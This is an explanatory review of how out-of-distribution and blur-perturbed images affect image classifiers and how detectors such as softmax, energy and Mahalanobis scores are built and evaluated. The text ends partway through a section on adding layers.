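# Detecting perturbed and out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers, and how dataset complexity affects detection

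## Image classifiers, unusual inputs and how detection is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. An algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers in the network until it gives the right labels on a collection of example images, called the training set. In use, the network also receives images unlike those examples, such as a blurred photograph or a picture of something that isn't on its list. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such images before anyone relies on their labels. In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different one.

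### From pixels to probabilities

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result is the unit's activation.

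For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −3 and a constant of 0.1, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give a sum of 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5 and the unit is on. Swapping the inputs gives a sum of −1.0, so the activation is 0 and the unit is off. An activation pattern is the set of activations in one or more layers for a single image, recorded either as values or only as which units are on or off.

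In most image networks, a unit in an early layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply at every position. One set of weights might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur. Later layers combine these responses into larger and more abstract patterns. The features are the activations of the last layer before the class scores. ResNet-18, a small network used in many detection experiments, has 512 of them.

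The final layer converts the features into logits, one raw score per class. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network returns the first class, and its softmax confidence is the largest probability, 0.67.

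Softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these", because the probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 1. Some class therefore always ranks first. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, even though each is 10 lower.

A deeper reason is the training, which rewards a network only for telling the listed classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some property that separates cats from dogs, the network may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence. They argue that adding an "unseen" class during training does not solve this. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows the same problem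 with a network for handwritten digits, which assigned very high confidence to some pictures of clothing and quite low confidence to some real digits. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign that an image is unusual.

### The image collections

Four datasets recur throughout the research.

| Dataset | Content | Size of image | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
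| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of many kinds of object | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-1K | photographs from the web | varies, often cut to 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | about 1.2 million | 50,000 |

American census employees and high-school students wrote the digits in MNIST. The dataset's makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and put its centre of mass in the middle of the image, which removed most of the variation in size and position. The photographs in CIFAR and ImageNet were not standardised in this way. A dog in CIFAR-10 can face either way, fill the frame or sit in a corner, against grass or a sofa. Both CIFAR datasets are drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, an older collection whose makers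 gathered images from the web and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, and most researchers use the part called ImageNet-1K.

### Blur, and other changes that keep the label

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour dx pixels across and dy pixels down gets a weight proportional to exp(−(dx² + dy²) / 2σ²), and the weights add up to 1. The standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. At σ = 1, a pixel's own value gets a weight of about 16%, each of its four direct neighbours gets a little under 10%, and more distant pixels contribute the rest. At σ = 2, the pixel's own weight falls to 4%. Blurring softens edges and fades details finer than a few pixels.

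The same σ blurs a small image more heavily than a large one. Two pixels are a fourteenth of the width of an MNIST digit image but less than a hundredth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Anyone comparing blurred digits with blurred photographs therefore has to define "equally blurred".

A perturbation, such as blur, noise or a change in contrast, alters an image without changing its correct label. The research literature treats perturbations as a type of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the relation between image and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. Covariate shift also includes drawings and cartoons of familiar objects.

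Semantic shift is a change of content, where the image shows a class that the network never trained on. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define it as having no classes in common between the training and test labels. They spent much of their effort on cases where this definition is hard to apply. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as either a new class or an odd-looking example of a known one. Some of ImageNet's own categories, such as violin and viola, are so alike that human labellers mix them up.

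The two sorts of change can appear at different depths in a network. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four main blocks. Photographs of the other six classes produced much the same activations as ordinary test images in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. Photographs of house numbers, which have different colours and textures, already stood out in the early layers, though some datasets of this kind looked more normal in later layers. The largest activation is a crude summary of a layer, but the result suggests that the choice of layer partly determines which kind of unusual image a detector can find.

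### Near and far

OOD images can resemble the training images closely (near-OOD) or hardly at all (far-OOD). Most researchers take the two groups from OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and code library, and *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) still uses them. For a CIFAR-10 network, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD because both show single objects in small photographs. Its far-OOD group contains MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. CIFAR-100 is an especially clean test because it comes from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10 and differs from it mainly in its classes.

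Near-OOD does not mean quite the same thing from one dataset to the next. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) put Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures of clothes, in the near group for MNIST because the backgrounds look similar. A shirt is surely further from a 7 than a CIFAR-100 wolf is from a CIFAR-10 dog, so a good near-OOD result on digits may partly reflect an easier test. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort its OOD sets by content, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did. Near-OOD on ImageNet is therefore harder partly because of how the groups were defined.

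### One blurred image, two right answers

Whether a detector for a digit classifier should flag a blurred but still readable 7 depends on the detector's purpose. Wang and colleagues use the example of a car whose vision system was trained on daytime scenes. One detector should flag a bicycle if the system has no bicycle class. Another should flag night scenes, where the classes are familiar but the system is likely to make more mistakes. A third purpose is failure detection, which targets wrong labels regardless of where an image came from. As *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines it, the detector should reject new classes and perturbed images that the classifier gets wrong, but accept perturbed images that it gets right.

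| Image given to a digit classifier | New-class detector | Perturbation detector | Failure detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp 7, classifier answers 7 | accept | accept | accept |
| Blurred 7, classifier answers 7 | accept | flag | accept |
| Blurred 7, classifier answers 1 | accept | flag | flag |
| Sharp picture of a shirt | flag | accept | flag |

Most work on OOD detection aims to detect new classes. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still a dog and that flagging it is an error, because users would then discard a correct label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, also describes new classes as the mainstream target, but it notes that a minority want perturbed images flagged too, because accuracy tends to fall on them. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to opposite scores for the same behaviour. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*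 (2022) criticised existing benchmarks for either omitting perturbed images of known classes or counting them as OOD. A detector that reacts strongly to blur would score better if a benchmark counted those images as OOD, and much worse if it counted them as normal.

Real detectors do not separate covariate shift from new classes. Yang and colleagues zoomed in slightly on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but the photograph's rank on two modern detectors fell by 38.4% and 39.6%. This is only one picture, but it fits their wider finding that such detectors respond more to covariate shift than to new classes. Training a network to ignore blur also leaves a perturbation detector with less signal, because the network's later activations change less when an image is blurred.

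### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector gives each image an anomaly score, with higher scores for images that seem less normal. A simple score is 1 minus the softmax confidence; other detectors measure how far an image's activations lie from those of normal images. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every image that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD images but also raises more false alarms.

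To see how researchers evaluate the scores, suppose five ordinary digits score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five pictures of clothing score 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, with ties counting half. Five clothing images and five digits make 25 pairs. The clothing image with score 3 scores higher than two digits and ties with one, which counts as 2.5. The one with score 6 scores higher than four digits, which adds 4. The other three score higher than all five digits, which adds 15. The AUROC is therefore 21.5 / 25 = 0.86. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

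FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. A lower value is better. With only five digits, accepting four would be 80%, so the threshold must be just above 7 to accept all five. That threshold also accepts the clothing images with scores 3 and 6, so the FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 0.40.

Suppose the odd digit had scored 5 instead of 7. The AUROC would rise only from 0.86 to 0.90, but the FPR95 would halve to 0.20. One digit has this much influence only because there are just five. On a full test set, raising the top 5% of ID scores by any amount would not move the threshold, which depends only on the score that 95% of ID images stay below.

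Published FPR95 figures need care when compared, because papers differ on which images count as "positive". Yang and colleagues, in the first OpenOOD, treated ID images as the positives, which gives the definition above. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treated OOD images as the positives, so FPR95 became the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. For the ten images here, catching all five pictures of clothing takes a threshold of 3, which also flags three of the five digits, so FPR95 is 0.60 instead of 0.40. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

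Neither measure reflects how rare OOD images are in practice. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images flags 500 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. If only ten OOD images were mixed in with the digits, at least 98% of the alarms would be false.

A low AUROC can also have more than one cause. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A detector that measured distance between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily and no threshold could have separated them reliably.

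### Kinds of evidence

Research on these detectors rests on several kinds of evidence. An experiment that blurs the same images by increasing amounts can show that blur changes a network's activations, at least for the networks and blur strengths tested. Researchers can use statistical theory to work out how detection must worsen as normal activations vary more, provided that the activations follow the distribution the theory assumes. Running one detector on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 shows whether the results differ but reveals little about why, because the two datasets differ in colour, content and background all at once. Large benchmarks test whether a pattern holds across dozens of detectors, but their OOD images mostly come from other collections, so a detector that appears to recognise a new class may be responding to the change of collection. Researchers can also quantify complexity from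 the images themselves, for instance by estimating a dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its images vary locally. Linking complexity to detection takes a further experiment that varies the complexity and holds the rest fixed.

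## What blurring does to a classifier's accuracy, confidence and activations

In the simplest perturbation experiment, researchers take test images that a network labels well, blur them by a known amount and run the network again. Any change in the output comes from the blur. Researchers have run such experiments on photographs, digits and medical images since at least 2016, and some have also recorded the network's activations.

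### Early measurements on photographs

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, distorted by blur, noise, low contrast or one of two kinds of compression. Compression had little effect until it was severe, and low contrast also did fairly little harm, but blur and noise reduced the performance of all four networks. VGG-16, the most robust of the four, classified a Persian cat as a toy poodle under Gaussian blur of σ = 2. Dodge and Karam suggested that the networks might recognise objects by their texture, which blur removes.

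Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, measured VGG-16's loss of accuracy in more detail. They resized ImageNet's validation photographs so that the shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred them, and resized them again for the network. Their main blur imitated an out-of-focus lens by replacing each pixel with the unweighted average of all pixels within a radius r. They reported top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five the network rates most probable.

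| Blur, in pixels at size 384 | Top-5 accuracy, network run at size 256 | Top-5 accuracy, network run at size 512 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.88% | 90.76% |
| defocus, r = 2 | 88.06% | 85.43% |
| defocus, r = 4 | 81.48% | 66.86% |
| defocus, r = 6 | 72.69% | 40.64% |
| defocus, r = 8 | 60.97% | 22.52% |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 62.38% | 19.76% |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 17.39% | 3.41% |

Defocus of radius 8 and Gaussian blur of σ = 4 did almost the same damage, which makes sense because the standard deviation of a uniform disk along each axis is half its radius. The two columns differ much more than the two kinds of blur do, even though they come from the same blurred photographs. Enlarging a photograph to 512 also enlarges its blur, while the network's first layers still respond to details a few pixels wide.

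VGG-16 was not unusually fragile. A ResNet, the newer design of the time, fell from 92.89% to 66.14% at radius 8.

### Blurred digits

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) built a similar test for handwritten digits by applying 15 perturbations to the MNIST test set. A simple network classified 99.22% of the unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 94.01% under glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, and to 93.67% under motion blur, which smears the digit along a random line. Each blur raised the error rate about eightfold, from 0.78% to around 6%.

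Moving the digit within the frame was far worse, at 56.33%, probably because the network had seen almost no off-centre digits in training. A perturbation that barely affects a human reader can therefore reduce a classifier's performance more than blur does if the training images never varied in that way.

Mu and Gilmer chose the strength of each perturbation to be high enough to cause errors but low enough to keep the digits readable. They also left plain Gaussian blur out of their final 15 perturbations, although it was among their 31 candidates. These figures therefore don't establish that blur harms digit classifiers less than photograph classifiers.

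### What has changed since 2016

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. Convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 and ResNet, start from small neighbourhoods of pixels instead.

Transformers tend to lose less accuracy under blur than convolutional networks. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten networks on 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, with each photograph resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Under Gaussian blur of σ = 2, the five convolutional networks kept an average of 68.3% of their sharp-image accuracy, and the five transformers kept 83.6%. The best transformer, DeiT3, kept 93.5%.

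The two groups overlap, though. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, kept 75.5%, while a plain vision transformer kept 73.1%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, did no better than the much older ResNet-50 (both about 64%). The networks also differed in training, so these differences can't be attributed to architecture alone.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the old suggestion about texture. They compared blur with a distortion that bends shapes and leaves more of the texture intact. A fair comparison needs the two to be equally destructive, so they measured how well the 16 categories separated in a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements. If J is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, the damage is

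SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(sharp)

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under the bending. This supports Dodge and Karam's suggestion, at least for these networks and these two distortions.

Small images are still a problem, even for transformers. Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, classified single cells in microscope images only 40 pixels wide. They asked whether it matters if blur happens before the image shrinks, as with a badly focused lens, or afterwards, as in most robustness tests. To make the two equal in strength, they scaled the earlier blur by the ratio of the image sizes:

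σ(before) = σ(after) × original size / 40

With this correction, it hardly mattered whether the images were blurred before or after shrinking. Their small transformer scored 0.917 on sharp images by macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cells and false labels and gives each class equal weight. At σ = 1.6, it scored 0.580 with blur before shrinking and 0.598 with blur after. A small ResNet scored 0.554 on sharp images, then 0.435 and 0.445 under the same two conditions. The transformer was still the most accurate under blur, but it lost more than a third of its score, while the ResNet lost about a fifth. Neither lost much up to σ = 0.4.

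*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small, ordinary photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on sharp images got about 93% right on sharp test images and about 20% under blur of σ = 2, compared with 10% for guessing.

These experiments used images of very different sizes. Dividing σ by the image's width, or by its shorter side for the VGG-16 photographs, puts them on one rough scale:

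| Network and images | σ in pixels | σ as share of image size | Share of sharp-image score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs at 384 | 4 | 1.0% | 69% |
| VGG-16, photographs at 384 | 8 | 2.1% | 19% |
| five convolutional networks, photographs at 224 | 2 | 0.9% | 68% |
| five transformers, photographs at 224 | 2 | 0.9% | 84% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 at 32 | 2 | 6.3% | about 22% |
| small transformer, cells at 40 | 1.6 | 4.0% | 65% |
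| small ResNet, cells at 40 | 1.6 | 4.0% | 80% |

The last column mixes top-5 accuracy, ordinary accuracy and macro-F1, so only large differences between scores are meaningful. Even so, blur of 4% of the image width harmed the cell transformer about as much as blur of 1% harmed VGG-16. Scaling blur to image size is therefore not enough to make it equivalent across datasets, which also differ in how much fine detail is needed to tell their classes apart.

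### Confidence falls too

A network that makes more mistakes could remain just as sure of itself. VGG-16 didn't. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the entropy of its output probabilities,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The mean entropy rose from 1.18 on sharp photographs to 2.61 at defocus radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, an entropy of 1.18 corresponds to an even choice among about 3 classes, and 3.80 to one among about 45.

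They also reported the cross-entropy, which is high when a network gives the correct class a low probability. For a network whose confidence matches its accuracy, the two measures are equal on average. The measures stayed close even at radius 8, at 3.80 and 3.87, so VGG-16 seems to have lost about as much confidence as it should have. A detector that flags low softmax confidence could have used this drop to detect blurred images.

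### Following blur through the layers

Dodge and Karam compared VGG-16's activations for a sharp image and a blurred version of it. Blur changed the activations of the first layer only slightly, but the difference grew through the network and was large by the last convolutional layer. The evidence is thin because they showed this for only one photograph, of a Persian cat.

Vasiljevic and colleagues made a similar comparison using on/off patterns. At each position in the image, they counted how many units switched on or off when they blurred the photograph at radius 8. The patterns differed at all five depths they examined, including the early ones. This may not contradict Dodge and Karam's result, because a weak activation can switch off without changing much in value, and Vasiljevic and colleagues probably used a stronger blur. This comparison, too, rests on one example image.

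Later measurements cover many more images and often use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two sets of activations. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports the similarity between activations for sharp and blurred ImageNet photographs in a network trained by filling in hidden parts of images. It fell from 0.966 under the mildest blur to 0.790 under the strongest.

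*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) measures the effects of blur at several stages of a classifier that first scores an image on human-readable concepts and then derives a label from those scores. Under the strongest motion blur, the image's features had a similarity of 0.68 to the original, but the top-scoring concept changed for 92% of images and accuracy was 18%. A modest change in the direction of the features can thus be enough to change the predicted label. A change of this size may be easy or hard to detect, depending on how much the features of sharp images differ from one another.

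### Do blurred images move together?

If blur shifted the features of all images in the same direction, the features of a blurred batch would have a recognisable offset, but if the direction differed for each image, a blurred image might look like just another unusual picture.

Joshi, Haney and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring*, took everyday photographs from the MS COCO collection and blurred the box around the main object, leaving the background sharp. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet objects, the features of the blurred photographs moved as a group away from those of the sharp ones, but in a second ResNet-18, trained to recognise scenes, they hardly moved. The features a network has learned therefore affect how visible a given blur is in its activations. Joshi and colleagues judged the movement by eye, from a two-dimensional plot of a few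 classes.

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, put numbers on the idea with a vision transformer and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They split the features of an altered image into four parts:

h(altered) = h(original) + Δ(all) + Δ(class) + δ

Here Δ(all) is a shift common to every image, Δ(class) is an extra shift common to one class, and δ is the remaining shift for the individual image. Under strong Gaussian noise, the altered features had an average cosine similarity of −0.44 to the originals. Subtracting Δ(all) raised it to 0.51, and subtracting Δ(class) as well raised it to 0.64. Most of the change in direction that these subtractions corrected was therefore common to all images.

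That breakdown is for noise, but Murphy and colleagues also tried the correction on a set of 15 perturbations that includes several blurs. Estimating the shift from 64 images and subtracting it raised the transformer's average accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. This gain is small, so the common shift explains only part of the lost accuracy. *Mint* (2025) makes the stronger assumption in its theory that a perturbation adds one fixed direction, multiplied by its severity, plus random noise.

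*HOLE* (2025) examines how CIFAR-10 images cluster in a late layer of a vision transformer. It counts 33 clusters for unaltered images and 34 under mild motion blur, where accuracy is 93.8%. Under the strongest noise it counts 128, because each class broke into small pieces rather than merging. A purely common shift would have moved the clusters without changing their number, so a common shift may describe mild perturbations better than severe ones.

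### Why outputs drift towards an average

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the loss of confidence. It reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which is the best prediction the network could make without seeing the image. For a classifier, this constant is the proportion of each label in the training set, so for CIFAR-10 it is a probability of 0.1 for each class.

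In matrix form, with incoming activations φ, weights W and constants b, each layer computes

φ(next) = max(0, Wφ + b)

The drift then happens in four steps.

1. Training shapes W around the few directions in which the activations of training images mostly lie. Activations along those directions pass through strongly.
2. The activations of a shifted image lie partly outside those directions, so Wφ comes out smaller.
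3. The loss repeats from layer to layer, and little of the image's own contribution reaches the end.
4. The constants b do not depend on the image and do not shrink. They come to dominate the output, and in a trained network they produce something close to the average label mix.

Suppose a ten-class network has equal constants for all classes, and a sharp image adds 8 to the logit of one class. That class then gets a probability of 0.997. Its probability drops to 0.45 if the image adds only 2, to 0.20 if it adds 0.8, and to 0.10, the same as every other class, if it adds nothing.

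Kang and colleagues checked each step separately. In the later layers, Wφ did shrink as the shift grew, and a smaller part of φ lay along the main directions of W. When they replaced Wφ with zero near the end of the network, the constants alone produced an output close to the average label mix. They also proved a version of the result for simplified networks without constants in the inner layers. When such networks are very deep and wide, training drives the weights in each layer towards a single direction, so activations with little component along that direction shrink almost to zero.

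For these internal checks they rotated MNIST digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, rather than blurring either. Rotation is an odd perturbation for digits, since a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9. Elsewhere they did test Gaussian blur, on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. It shrank the activations and moved the predictions towards the average, as the explanation requires.

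Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, had the opposite effect in the same network. The activations and the estimated ages both increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, are another exception. On MNIST they produced larger activations than normal digits and predictions further from the average. An attacker searches for the directions to which the weights respond, so a detector that relies on shrinking activations would miss such images.

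The drift is a tendency that not all networks show. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts it with networks whose outputs grow linearly as inputs move away from the training data. It attributes the difference partly to normalisation layers, which bound activations, and to softmax, whose probabilities cannot exceed 1. Softmax probabilities can still approach 1 for the wrong class, as they did in Valdenegro-Toro's digit network when it was given images of clothing.

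VGG-16's rising entropy is consistent with a partial drift toward the average label mix. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so that mix has an entropy of about 6.9. At radius 8 the network's entropy had reached only 3.80, and the right class was still in its top five for 61% of the photographs, so its output still depended substantially on the image.

Shrinking also differs from the common shift that Murphy and colleagues measured. If normal features are centred on zero, shrinking them all by the same factor leaves their average at zero, but in the transformer the average moved. Perturbing images can apparently both shrink their features and shift the average, and a detector that checks for only one of these changes may miss the other.

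### Training on blur makes it harder to see

Vasiljevic and colleagues tested whether blur destroys the information a classifier needs or only presents it in an unfamiliar form. They trained VGG-16 for three more passes through the ImageNet training set, using a mix of sharp photographs and ones at four levels of defocus.

| VGG-16, run at size 256 | Original network | After training on blur |
|---|---|---|
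| Top-5 accuracy, sharp | 90.88% | 90.59% |
| Top-5 accuracy, r = 8 | 60.97% | 87.01% |
| Mean entropy, sharp | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Mean entropy, r = 8 | 3.80 | 1.66 |

Most of the information had evidently survived the blurring. But entropy is a weaker sign of blur in the retrained network, where the gap between sharp and heavily blurred photographs shrank from 2.62 to 0.53. In the one image whose on/off patterns were compared, the early layers still reacted to blur, but the fourth of the five depths examined reacted less than before, and the fifth hardly reacted. A perturbation detector that also reads early layers might therefore still detect the blur.

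The benefit of training on blurred images depends on the kind of blur used. Training on defocus blur raised accuracy under simulated camera shake from 69.02% to 80.78%, but lowered it under horizontal motion blur from 83.32% to 80.66%. A network trained only on blur of radius 8 reached 88.43% at that radius but 16.10% on sharp photographs, which were unlike its training data.

Digits show the same pattern. When Mu and Gilmer trained their network further on one kind of blur, its accuracy on that kind rose to 98.58% for glass blur and 99.28% for motion blur. Training on all their other perturbations, which included other kinds of blur, gave only 96.14% on glass blur and 94.71% on motion blur.

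When Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues blurred only 10 to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy under blur of σ = 2 rose from about 20% to more than 80%. Two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy on sharp images can therefore react very differently to blur, so anyone who tests a detector on blurred images needs to know whether the classifier was trained with blur.

In a vision transformer, the effect on the inner layers may be smaller. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained the standard model ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Its accuracy on blurred photographs, counting only its first answer, rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. Accuracy on sharp and noisy photographs barely changed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at about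 5 percentage points, so confidence probably rose along with accuracy.

Gao and colleagues broke the activations of the second-to-last transformer layer into simpler components and compared those of each sharp photograph with those of its blurred copy. The similarities were nearly the same before and after retraining, so blur still disturbed the late activations about as much, although the retrained model reached the right class in an earlier layer. Vasiljevic and colleagues saw a different result in VGG-16, but they used different methods, and their result comes from one photograph. If Gao and colleagues' result holds for other transformers, a detector could still find blur in the activations of a network even when blur no longer reduces its accuracy much.

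## How detectors learn what normal activations look like

Blur and unfamiliar content both change a network's activations, but activations also differ from one ordinary image to the next. A detector therefore needs a description of normal activations. Most of the detectors below are post-hoc, meaning developers add them to a trained classifier without changing its weights. Building one usually takes five steps.

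1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations in one or more layers.
2. Summarise the recorded activations, for example as an average and a typical variation for each class.
3. Define an anomaly score that measures how far a new image's activations lie from the summary.
4. Score some normal images that played no part in steps 1 and 2, and set the threshold so that most of them pass, typically 95%.
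5. In use, score each new image and flag it if its score reaches the threshold.

Step 4 needs new images because many summaries fit the training images too closely. For example, a detector that stores its training images and measures the distance to the closest one gives every training image a distance of zero. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) describes a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data. With a detector that stores its training images, such a threshold would probably reject more than 5% of new normal images.

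### Scores from the output alone

The simplest detectors skip the first two steps and use only the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed 1 minus the softmax confidence as a baseline score. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score can still work, because detection depends only on the order of the images, and real digits usually got even higher confidence. The energy score uses the logits z without turning them into probabilities:

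s = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that normal images tend to have lower energy. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41, while logits of −8, −9 and −10 give 7.59, even though the softmax probabilities are the same. If the activations change but the logits stay the same, neither the energy nor the softmax probabilities change.

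### Fitting a Gaussian to each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution extended to many dimensions. If f(x) is the list of features for image x, the detector first computes the mean of each class c from its N_c training images:

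μ_c = (1 / N_c) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)

It then computes one covariance matrix S, which all classes share, from all N training images:

S = (1 / N) Σ_c Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

The diagonal of S holds the variance of each feature around its class mean. The other entries record how strongly each pair of features varies together. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

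s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each deviation by the normal variation in its direction. Suppose a network has only two features and, for one class, both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Each variance is then 4, and the off-diagonal entries of S are 3.2.

| Image | Features | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis score |
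|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 and 12 | 2.83 | 1.1 |
| B | 12 and 8 | 2.83 | 10 |

The two images are equally far from the mean, but A lies in the direction in which normal images vary most, and B in the direction in which they vary least. If the features follow this Gaussian, 57% of normal images score higher than A and fewer than 1% score higher than B.

Checking the features one at a time would miss the difference, because each feature of B is only one standard deviation from its mean. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses a similar picture to explain why detectors moved from single-unit checks to the Mahalanobis distance. Single-unit checks also produce many false alarms. A limit of three standard deviations accepts 99.7% of normal values for one unit, but with 512 independent units, about 75% of normal images would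 exceed the limit in at least one unit.

#### Why a Gaussian?

Lee and colleagues justify their choice with algebra. If each class follows a Gaussian with its own mean and the shared S, the log probability of class c contains the term

−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Multiplying this out gives a term, fᵀS⁻¹f, that is the same for every class and so cancels when classes are compared. The rest is linear in f, like a network's last layer before softmax. The shared term grows as the features move away from the origin in any direction. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, so the score can respond to changes that don't affect the softmax output.

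Gaussian features would lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well with features that aren't Gaussian. Lee and colleagues checked the assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, which matched the accuracy of the network's own predictions. This is good evidence that the class means are well separated, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the distribution around each mean, which also affects the anomaly score.

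S⁻¹ exists only if the features vary in every direction, and *Igeood* (2022) points out that they often don't. Programmers therefore use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the training features don't vary. As a result, the detector doesn't penalize an image for departing from the mean in those directions, even though such a departure is highly abnormal.

#### Adding layers and tuning them

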